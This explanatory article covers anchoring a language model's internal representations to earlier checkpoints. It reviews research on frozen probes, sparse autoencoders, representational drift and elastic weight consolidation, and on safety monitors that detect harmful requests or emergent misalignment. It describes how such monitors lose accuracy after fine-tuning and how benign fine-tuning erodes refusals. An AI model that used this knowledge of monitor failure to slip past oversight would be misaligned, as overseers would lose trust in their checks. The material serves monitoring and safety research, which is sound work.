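# Anchoring internal representations to earlier checkpoints during continued training

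## What does it mean to anchor a model's representations to an earlier checkpoint?

Anchoring keeps a neural network close to an earlier version of itself during further training. It adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimizes, and this penalty grows as the network moves away from the earlier version. Engineers use anchoring to stop networks from losing old skills while they learn new ones. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks represent information, have another reason to use it. Once they have found where a language model represents a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, they want it to stay there.

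### Checkpoints and continued training

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step. Continued training starts from a checkpoint and trains the model further, usually with different data or a different objective.

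Language models go through several such rounds. OLMo-3, an open family of models, has public checkpoints from the end of four stages: initial training on general text, which produces the base model; supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference training, in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones; and reinforcement learning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested all four checkpoints on questions with planted hints and found that the tendency to follow the hints came mainly from supervised fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune the finished model again on medical, legal or coding material. *SafeTune* (2026) points out that this can weaken the model's refusals even when the material contains nothing harmful.

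Anchoring picks one of these versions as the reference checkpoint. Its weights stay frozen, and the penalty compares every later version with it.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a hidden state, also called an activation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Each vector has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in the mid-sized models that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

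Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this "linear representation hypothesis" as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the hidden state and each c is the vector for one concept in the input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "linear representation hypothesis" refers to a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. This matters for anchoring because if all hidden states rotate together, their relative positions stay the same, but a classifier fitted to the old axes may fail.

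Nghiem and colleagues found directions for seven traits, among them honesty and power-seeking, by contrast. For each trait they wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, paired every instruction with 30 questions, and recorded the hidden state at the last input token. With m⁺ and m⁻ as the averages of the two groups of 150 hidden states, the trait's direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

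d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

The dot product h · d then measures how far any hidden state lies along the trait.

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The simplest kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) scores a text of n tokens by averaging w · xⱼ over its hidden states xⱼ, where w is a learned vector. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect misuse.

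Researchers can fit a probe to the reference checkpoint and apply it unchanged to later ones (a frozen probe), or fit a new probe to the later checkpoint (a refit probe). Here, a reader is anything that extracts a concept from hidden states. The model's own later layers are also readers, but continued training changes them along with the rest of the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

Fitting a probe requires choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a longer vector z of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form:

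z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are trained to minimise the squared error between ĥ and h. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. This sparsity reflects the idea that a language contains many concepts but a single sentence uses only a few, so the dictionary can be much larger than the hidden state. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and penalises large feature values instead of using TopK.

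For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the hidden state, without offsets, and keeps only the largest score. For the hidden state (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so z = (0, 0, 2.0), and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), the original hidden state. If the third feature is active on harmful requests and inactive otherwise, one entry of z holds the information that the hidden state spreads over two numbers.

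People, or another language model, label a feature "harmful" after looking at the texts on which it is strongly active and describing what those texts have in common. Some features have no simple description. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs have done worse than simple probes at detecting known concepts in large evaluations. They think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had specified.

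### Drift

Drift is the change in a hidden state for the same input between two checkpoints:

Δh(x) = h(x; later checkpoint) − h(x; reference checkpoint)

Suppose further training moves the hidden state of the toy example from (1.2, 1.6) to (2, 0). The three features now score 2.0, 0 and 1.2. The old SAE activates the first feature, leaves the "harmful" one at zero, and still rebuilds the hidden state perfectly, so checking the reconstruction error would reveal no problem.

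Measuring drift requires a fixed set of inputs. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on a sequence of tasks and ran the same held-out examples from the first task through every checkpoint. The resulting vectors can be compared one by one or as a whole arrangement. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score from 0 to 1, compares the arrangement and ignores rotations and uniform rescaling (Karasan, 2026, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*). If every hidden state in the toy space turned by the same angle, CKA would stay at 1 while the old SAE assigned the wrong features. High CKA is therefore weak evidence that an old reader still works.

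### The anchored objective and where to measure distance

Nearly all anchors fit one formula. Let θ stand for the current weights, θ₀ for those of the reference checkpoint, and A for the anchor inputs, the fixed set of inputs on which the two models are compared:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · average over x in A of D[ r(x; θ), r(x; θ₀) ]

L_task is the ordinary loss on the new material, r(x; θ) is the quantity the anchor constrains when the model processes x, and D is a distance. The number λ sets the weight on staying close to the checkpoint relative to learning the new material. The anchor has no effect at λ = 0, and the model hardly changes when λ is very large. When Si and Qin strengthened an anchor on hidden states, drift shrank and accuracy on the old task held, but the network learned later tasks less well, a loss of plasticity.

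The choice of r gives four main kinds of anchor.

| Place | What the penalty compares | A typical distance | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ with θ₀ | Squared difference | Any effect of the small weight changes it tolerates |
| Outputs | Probabilities of the next token | KL divergence | Internal changes that leave the predictions alone |
| Hidden states | Vectors at chosen layers | Squared difference | How later layers use those vectors |
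| SAE features | Feature values from a frozen SAE | Angle between feature vectors, difference in active features | Whatever the SAE does not capture, and how later layers use the features |

The simplest weight anchor needs no anchor inputs. Elastic weight consolidation, its best-known refinement, uses old data to estimate which weights matter most and penalises changes to those more heavily. An output anchor usually uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a typical design for anchoring hidden states. A frozen copy of the pretrained model runs beside the model being trained, a penalty pulls the latter's hidden states toward the copy's, and the developers discard the copy after training. Zhang and colleagues compared SAE features instead because hidden states superimpose many concepts, so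 a penalty on the raw vector makes it hard to protect one concept without obstructing others.

These anchors differ in what they would guarantee if the distance from the earlier checkpoint were zero. Identical weights guarantee identical hidden states and outputs on every input. Identical hidden states at one layer guarantee identical SAE features at that layer, but the layers above may still have changed. Identical outputs guarantee very little about the model's internal representations. In practice, no anchor reaches zero distance while the model learns something, and anchors on hidden states, SAE features or outputs act directly only on the anchor inputs.

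*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) compared anchors on weights, outputs, and attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. All three kept the model near its pretrained scores. The output anchor preserved task accuracy but masked what happened to the attention patterns. The weight anchor preserved both accuracy and attention patterns but prevented meaningful learning from the new data, even with a penalty coefficient, λ, of only one ten-millionth. Such a small coefficient can still constrain the model tightly because the penalty sums the squared changes to every weight.

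### Abilities, behaviour and readability

People may anchor a model to preserve its abilities (what it can still do when a task calls for it), its behaviour (what it does in ordinary use), or the readability of its concepts (whether a tool fitted to the reference checkpoint still extracts them correctly). Papers on forgetting often don't distinguish these goals, but experiments have shown that training can preserve one without another.

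A model can keep an ability after it has mostly stopped displaying it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules. Yet when deleted rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still interpreted them and predicted the continuation almost as well as theory allows. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Abilities can also survive a large change in the hidden states. In Si and Qin's recurrent networks, which rehearsed old examples while learning 18 tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 0.95 or above, but the correlation between old and new hidden-state trajectories fell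 to 0.59 at the widest separation. Si and Qin did not test a frozen probe, but it would have received very different vectors.

A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint can fail on a later one even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Karasan describes how rotating a model's hidden states and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate leaves every output the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a limit on how much the hidden states can differ in such cases. Under standard conditions, two models that give identical output scores have final-layer hidden states related by an invertible affine map g, which is a linear transformation plus a shift. Every probe f on the first model therefore has an exact counterpart on the second, f ∘ g⁻¹, which undoes the map before applying f. The second model still contains the information f reads, but f can give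 wrong answers if it is applied without this correction.

Representations also drift during ordinary training. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of the Python language through the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For 16 of the elements, Wilam could check the model's loss at positions where grammar fixes the next token, and it levelled off within the first 4% of training. But the sets of neurons that responded most to each element kept changing until the end. By then, only 14% of a typical early set still belonged to the current one, and Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the early set from that of removing random neurons. A list of neurons made early in training would therefore have become a poor guide to the model, even though the model's performance at those positions had barely changed.

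Finally, a probe can still detect harmful requests after the model has stopped reliably refusing them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned descendants. One of the original models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 training steps on harmless instructions it began to lay out a plan. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every descendant, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The separation was weaker at the last position before the answer, so the result depends on which token position is probed.

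### Why follow a concept through training

Finding where a model represents a concept takes work, and the result is established only for the checkpoint that was searched. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for where a 32-billion-parameter coding model represents its next sub-goal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They found it in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. From these outputs they correctly identified the coming operation about nine times in ten, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied the same signal into the model's activations as it processed a program in another language, the model usually carried out the operation there, which is evidence that it uses the signal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model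 Agents* (2026) likewise recovered the location of an agent's goal and its planned moves from hidden states. Anyone who wants to know whether further training alters a model's goals would rather reuse such a decoding method on later checkpoints than repeat the search at each one.

The same holds for safety monitors. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) notes that probes can flag conditions such as harmful requests, deceptive intent and impending refusal, but that they stay frozen while developers keep updating the models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) names tracking harmful behaviour as it occurs during training as a next step for its probes. Nghiem and colleagues have built such a monitor. Every ten training steps, they measured how far a model had moved along their seven fixed directions and used this to predict whether narrow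 fine-tuning had made it broadly harmful. On 468 checkpoints from datasets the monitor had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, though it may need recalibration if the training method changes.

Refitting a probe at each checkpoint only shows that the information is present somewhere in the new hidden states, as Cao and colleagues point out, whereas a frozen probe tests whether the old readout still works. Anchoring aims to keep the frozen probe valid. But monitors like that of Nghiem and colleagues detect movement along fixed directions, so an anchor that suppressed all movement would also suppress their warning signal.

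Anchoring can keep a model's hidden states close to where they were at an earlier checkpoint, so that a frozen probe still detects a concept, even as later layers learn to use those states differently. The main doubt is therefore whether anchoring keeps the concept trackable or only keeps the geometry similar.

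## What happens to readable concepts when nothing holds them in place?

Whether anchoring is worthwhile depends on how badly the tools that read a model's representations fail without it. Researchers have measured this for frozen probes and for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the results seem to conflict. Many frozen probes break after light fine-tuning, but others still work after much heavier training.

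### Frozen probes after routine updates

Duan fitted linear probes for four concepts to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied the probes unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update to the models. Each probe took as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers between 4 and 24. Duan fitted five probes per setting, each on a different sample of the training data, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and probe ("cells").

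Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Duan trained three such corrections, for following general instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal data from text. Duan applied each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, which made six updates. For the seventh, QLoRA, Duan trained the refusal correction on top of a model already compressed to 4 bits.

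Duan measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan decided in advance to count a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and to count a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as no longer working.

Quantization did almost no harm. Only 16 of its 840 cells (1.9%) had a big drop, and no probe fell below 0.70. By comparison, 43.3% of cells had a big drop with LoRA and 53.8% with QLoRA, and in both groups 13.75% of the probes ended below 0.70. Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the correction was merged into the weights, so the cause was the change in the weights and not the way the model was run. Duan's explanation is that developers design quantization to preserve what a model computes, while nothing in fine-tuning keeps the internal coordinates where they were.

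The four concepts differed widely:

| Concept | What the probe separates | Median starting AUC | Median change | Big drops | Final AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Texts with and without personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | High- and low-stakes versions of the same synthetic prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
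| Refusal | Unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each concept's 630 cells come from quantized models. Privacy had 360 big drops, and at most 16 of them can come from quantization, so at least 344 of its 420 fine-tuned cells (82%) crossed the threshold. Part of the reason may be that two of the seven LoRA updates directly retrained how the model handles personal data. But training a model to refuse left the refusal probe almost intact, so training on a concept doesn't necessarily break its probe.

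Small changes in AUC can also hide large drops in detection. A monitor that reads millions of prompts needs a threshold that produces few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median harmfulness probe's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points after an update, although its AUC fell by only 0.024.

### Moved or erased?

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning because the hidden states no longer contain the information or because they now encode it along another direction. Suppose that harmful requests have the hidden state (1, 0), harmless ones have (−1, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If fine-tuning rotates both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the frozen probe scores every request 0, but a refit probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning instead moves both to (0, 0), no refit probe can tell them apart.

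Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, and the median refit probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC, so the distinction had moved but was still linearly readable. Duan also got the frozen probes working again by mapping the new hidden states back toward the old ones without labels, which would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had destroyed the signal.

But the model may not use information that a refit probe can decode. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from the whole of pretraining. Their prompts listed six pairs of items, added distracting text and asked for the partner of one item. The final checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model got 272 of 400 questions wrong, but a probe on its hidden states decoded the right answer in 225 of those cases.

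### Why probes survived distillation

Tsatsos (2026) reached a far more favourable result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, which is a much heavier intervention than a LoRA update.

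Tsatsos measured how far the concept had moved by comparing the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one before and after training. Distillation rotated it by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees and chat training by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. Yet the AUC of the frozen probes changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts, not used to train the probes, the largest drop was 0.015.

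The geometry explains part of this. A linear probe with weight vector w responds only to movement along w. Suppose that the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with their centres d′ widths apart. Then, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

If the class direction rotates by an angle θ away from the probe, the separation shrinks from d′ to d′ cos θ. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUC of 0.95 only to about 0.92. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refit probe found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the measured angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to w and so did not affect the scores. Training also moved the two classes slightly further apart in every descendant, which offset some of the loss.

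By the same formula, a probe that starts with an AUC of 0.993, like the median refusal probe in Duan's table, loses 0.05 after a rotation of about 50 degrees, while one that starts at 0.848, like the median privacy probe, loses that much after only about 36 degrees. Some of the difference between concepts may therefore reflect how well their probes worked at the start. Starting AUC can't explain all of it, because harmfulness had far fewer big drops than privacy even though its figure, 38 degrees, is similar.

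The size of the update is a poor explanation for why Duan found so much more damage than Tsatsos, because the heavier training did less harm. The choice of layer probably matters little too. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe and Duan averaged over six, but when Tsatsos applied the old class direction at every layer of every model, the worst loss was 0.030.

The concept being probed is a better candidate explanation. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Duan's refusal probe used the same prompts and was the most stable of the four. The two experiments roughly agree where they overlap. Neither included a privacy probe on a distilled model, which would be the obvious way to separate the effect of the concept from that of the training.

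Token position may contribute. Duan formatted each prompt as a chat and read the last token, which in these models is a piece of formatting after the user's text. Tsatsos fed in the bare request and averaged its last eight tokens. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, then copied hidden states between checkpoints from different stages of post-training. From the middle layers onward, the copied states changed the model's answers when they came from positions after the text, but not from the text itself. If post-training mainly changes what the model computes at those later positions, probes there should become unreliable sooner. But position can't be the only factor, because Duan's stable refusal probe used the same final token as the fragile privacy probe.

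AUC makes the transferred probes look more reliable than they are. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if training adds the same vector to every hidden state, all scores shift equally and AUC stays the same, but a fixed alarm threshold is now wrong. Something like this happened in Tsatsos's experiment. AUC hardly changed, but at the original threshold, the probes falsely flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

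### Old dictionaries on new models

SAEs take much more compute to train than probes, so reusing one after fine-tuning would save more. Early results were encouraging. Tsatsos recounts that researchers in 2024 replaced the hidden states of the Mistral-7B chat model with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its base model. This preserved 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting text, on the usual scale, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The method failed on one of the models tested, Gemma v1 2B. The usual explanation for the successes was that the hidden states of base and chat models are very similar.

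Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found that when SAEs trained on a base model are applied to its chat version in conversations, most of the added reconstruction error comes from the new kind of text. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, and measured the share of variance in the hidden states that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised that share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

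When Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, 13% to 17% of tokens had hidden states with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two versions (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The sparse autoencoder (SAE) from before fine-tuning could still reconstruct these states fairly well, but with different features. The features active in both versions made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either. Since the SAE activates 100 features at a time, roughly 18 to 67 of the original 100 were still active. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning leaves the SAE's features usable but changes which ones a given text activates.

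Some of this turnover could be trivial. An SAE that keeps only the 100 strongest features may replace the weakest of them after a tiny change in the hidden state, and Galichin and colleagues did not report how much turnover a random change of the same size would cause. Their stronger evidence comes from refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 base-SAE features that harmful requests activated most relative to harmless ones, for both the base model and the chat model, and only five features were on both lists.

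They then combined the features on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing the chat model's approximation from its hidden states cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the base model's approximation from the same hidden states cut it only to about 70%. The change in active features was connected to a change in behaviour, so someone who had labelled the base model's list "harmful request" and watched only those features would have missed most of what drives refusal in the chat model.

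Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much sooner features change than hidden states do. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately, with 2,000 training examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. He ran held-out examples of the same task through the model before and after training, then compared the hidden states and the feature values that a frozen SAE with 262,144 features assigned to them. The table gives the cosine similarity with the original model at the end of training, first for hidden states and then for SAE features.

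| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

A cosine similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the new vector. In a space of 1,152 dimensions, a change of that size can switch individual features on or off. Hidden states in language models also tend to have a few very large coordinates, which, as Tsatsos notes, dominate the raw cosine and can mask changes in the others. A cosine of 0.96 between a model's hidden states and those of its reference checkpoint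 is therefore weak evidence that the old features still fire on the same inputs.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts features in early layers, since he counted 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence because he took the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so they only mean that he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By his own cosine figures, the features drifted much further at layer 22.

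### How features form, rotate and fade

Comparing two checkpoints through an old SAE is biased because the SAE fits one of them better. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint creates a different problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that each SAE numbers its features differently, and that matching them is error-prone because even two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features.

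A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, using a middle layer of the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If hₜ(x) is the hidden state at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ hₜ(x) + b)

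ĥₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + bₜ

The function σ sets most entries to zero. All checkpoints share one list of feature values f(x) for each input x, but each checkpoint has its own decoder Dₜ. A feature's column in Dₜ is its direction at that checkpoint, and the column's length measures how strongly the model represents the feature. A length near zero means the feature is absent.

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. Some exist in the untrained network, mostly as responses to single tokens, and decay as training goes on. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same point, feature directions turn sharply, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier ones. They then rotate slowly, and still resemble their post-turn directions at the end of training. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would be useless soon after that step, while one fitted later would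 lose accuracy gradually.

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven of the checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at that step could appear in at most 21 of them, or 66%. Most features therefore lasted almost to the end of training.

A feature that persists through training can still change its role. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a distant noun. Features for plural nouns contributed first. Later, the largest contributor shifted among three features that mark compound subjects or the end of a phrase like "near the desk". *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which used crosscoders to compare two or three checkpoints at a time, likewise found that features kept developing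 from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract grammatical ones after accuracy had levelled off.

A crosscoder can show that a feature has rotated or weakened, but because all checkpoints share the same feature values, it can't show directly that the feature has started to respond to different texts. Galichin and colleagues found this kind of change after chat training. A crosscoder would have to represent it as one feature that fades and another that grows.

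Fading is a more serious problem than rotation for anyone who wants to follow a concept. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on five pairs of image classes in sequence and tracked its features with a crosscoder. Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell as training continued. To test whether the features had only rotated away from the old classifier, they built a new one from the features' current directions. It restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped on the others, whose features had mainly become weaker. They describe this small experiment as preliminary, and Duan's refit probes suggest that fine-tuned language models mostly suffer from rotation. But refitting can only follow a feature that is still there. Once a feature has become weaker than the features that overlap with it, no later layer can recover it cleanly,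 so preventing that loss requires a constraint during training.

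## Does elastic weight consolidation keep representations in place?

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known constraint of this kind, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC penalises changes to important weights more heavily, so its effect on a representation depends on which weights count as important. The usual measure of importance is calculated from the model's outputs.

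### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

A simpler alternative is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where θ* is the reference checkpoint's weights (written θ₀ earlier), and so penalizes changes to all weights equally. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared it with EWC by training a network to classify handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed order, then a second, then a third. Ordinary training quickly ruined performance on the first task. The L2 penalty preserved more of it but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

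EWC's penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now learns task B from independent data D_B. The probability of the weights given all the data satisfies

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect training. The middle term is the posterior from task A, which is how plausible each setting of the weights is after seeing D_A. It acts as the prior for task B and contains everything the old data imply about the weights.

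Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on θ*. If θ* is at the peak, the slope there is zero, so the leading term describes how sharply the curve falls away:

log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights, which for a billion weights means 10¹⁸ entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made two simplifications. They replaced H with the Fisher information matrix, which matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum and requires only first derivatives, and they kept only its diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight. The loss becomes

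L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines the diagonal entries as

Fᵢ = average over x and y of (∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θᵢ)², evaluated at θ = θ*

The inputs x come from the old data, and the answers y are sampled from the model's own probabilities for each input. A weight has a large Fᵢ if a small change to it would noticeably change the probability the model gives those answers.

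For example, suppose one weight has F = 100 and another has F = 0.1, and training moves both by 0.1. At λ = 1, the first adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss, and the second adds ½ × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0005. An L2 penalty would add 0.005 for each. Under EWC, the second weight would have to move by about 3.2 to add as much to the loss as the first.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that EWC did significantly better on image tasks with Fisher weights than with equal ones. Replacing the Fisher weights with the squared gradients that the optimizer had already accumulated during training takes little extra compute and worked slightly better still.

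### Readable concepts that the outputs don't need

For small changes δ = θ − θ*, the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC is therefore close to an output anchor that needs no old data once training on the new task begins. If a weight affects a hidden state but hardly affects predictions on the reference data, its Fᵢ is near zero and EWC lets it move, even if a probe can read a concept perfectly from that hidden state.

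Such concepts are common enough to matter. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes recovered concepts with high accuracy even when the concepts were irrelevant to the model's task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a harassment report containing a toxic quotation and continues with the harmless word "removed". The model may represent the toxicity even though that word doesn't express it.

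Palit and colleagues traced which sparse features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed it every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered it from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the tokens.

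EWC would still give the toxicity probe some protection, because it would partly protect the weights behind features that fed both the probe and the token. Those features mattered too, since removing them lowered the toxicity score to 36.5. The Fisher information is also sensitive to small shifts in probability that leave the most likely token unchanged. But the experiment makes it plausible that a model could lose much of a readable concept while incurring only a small EWC penalty.

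Even for outputs, a low Fᵢ does not reliably mean that a weight is free to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that played an Atari game, but only in directions that their Fisher estimate marked as having no effect. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as when they spread the noise over all weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

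### Importance computed from a probe

One remedy would be to measure importance by the probe's output instead of the model's. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, supplies the mathematics, though he doesn't apply it to probes. He starts from any differentiable number s(x; θ) that further training should preserve on old inputs. For small weight changes, s changes by approximately g(x) · δ, where g(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights at the reference checkpoint. Penalising the squared change gives

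(λ/2) × average over x of (g(x) · δ)²

If s is the model's loss on each old example, this gives a common form of EWC. If s is a linear probe's score, w · h(x; θ), the same derivation gives an EWC penalty that protects the probe. Its diagonal version would set each weight's importance to the average of (∂s/∂θᵢ)².

No one appears to have published a test of whether elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps representations in place, though some methods for preserving safety come close to testing it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts ordinary EWC to keep a language model's safety training intact during fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) computes Fisher information from 500 prompts paired with safe responses, so importance still depends on the model's outputs. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalises movement of the hidden states along a safety direction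 and doesn't use weight importance.

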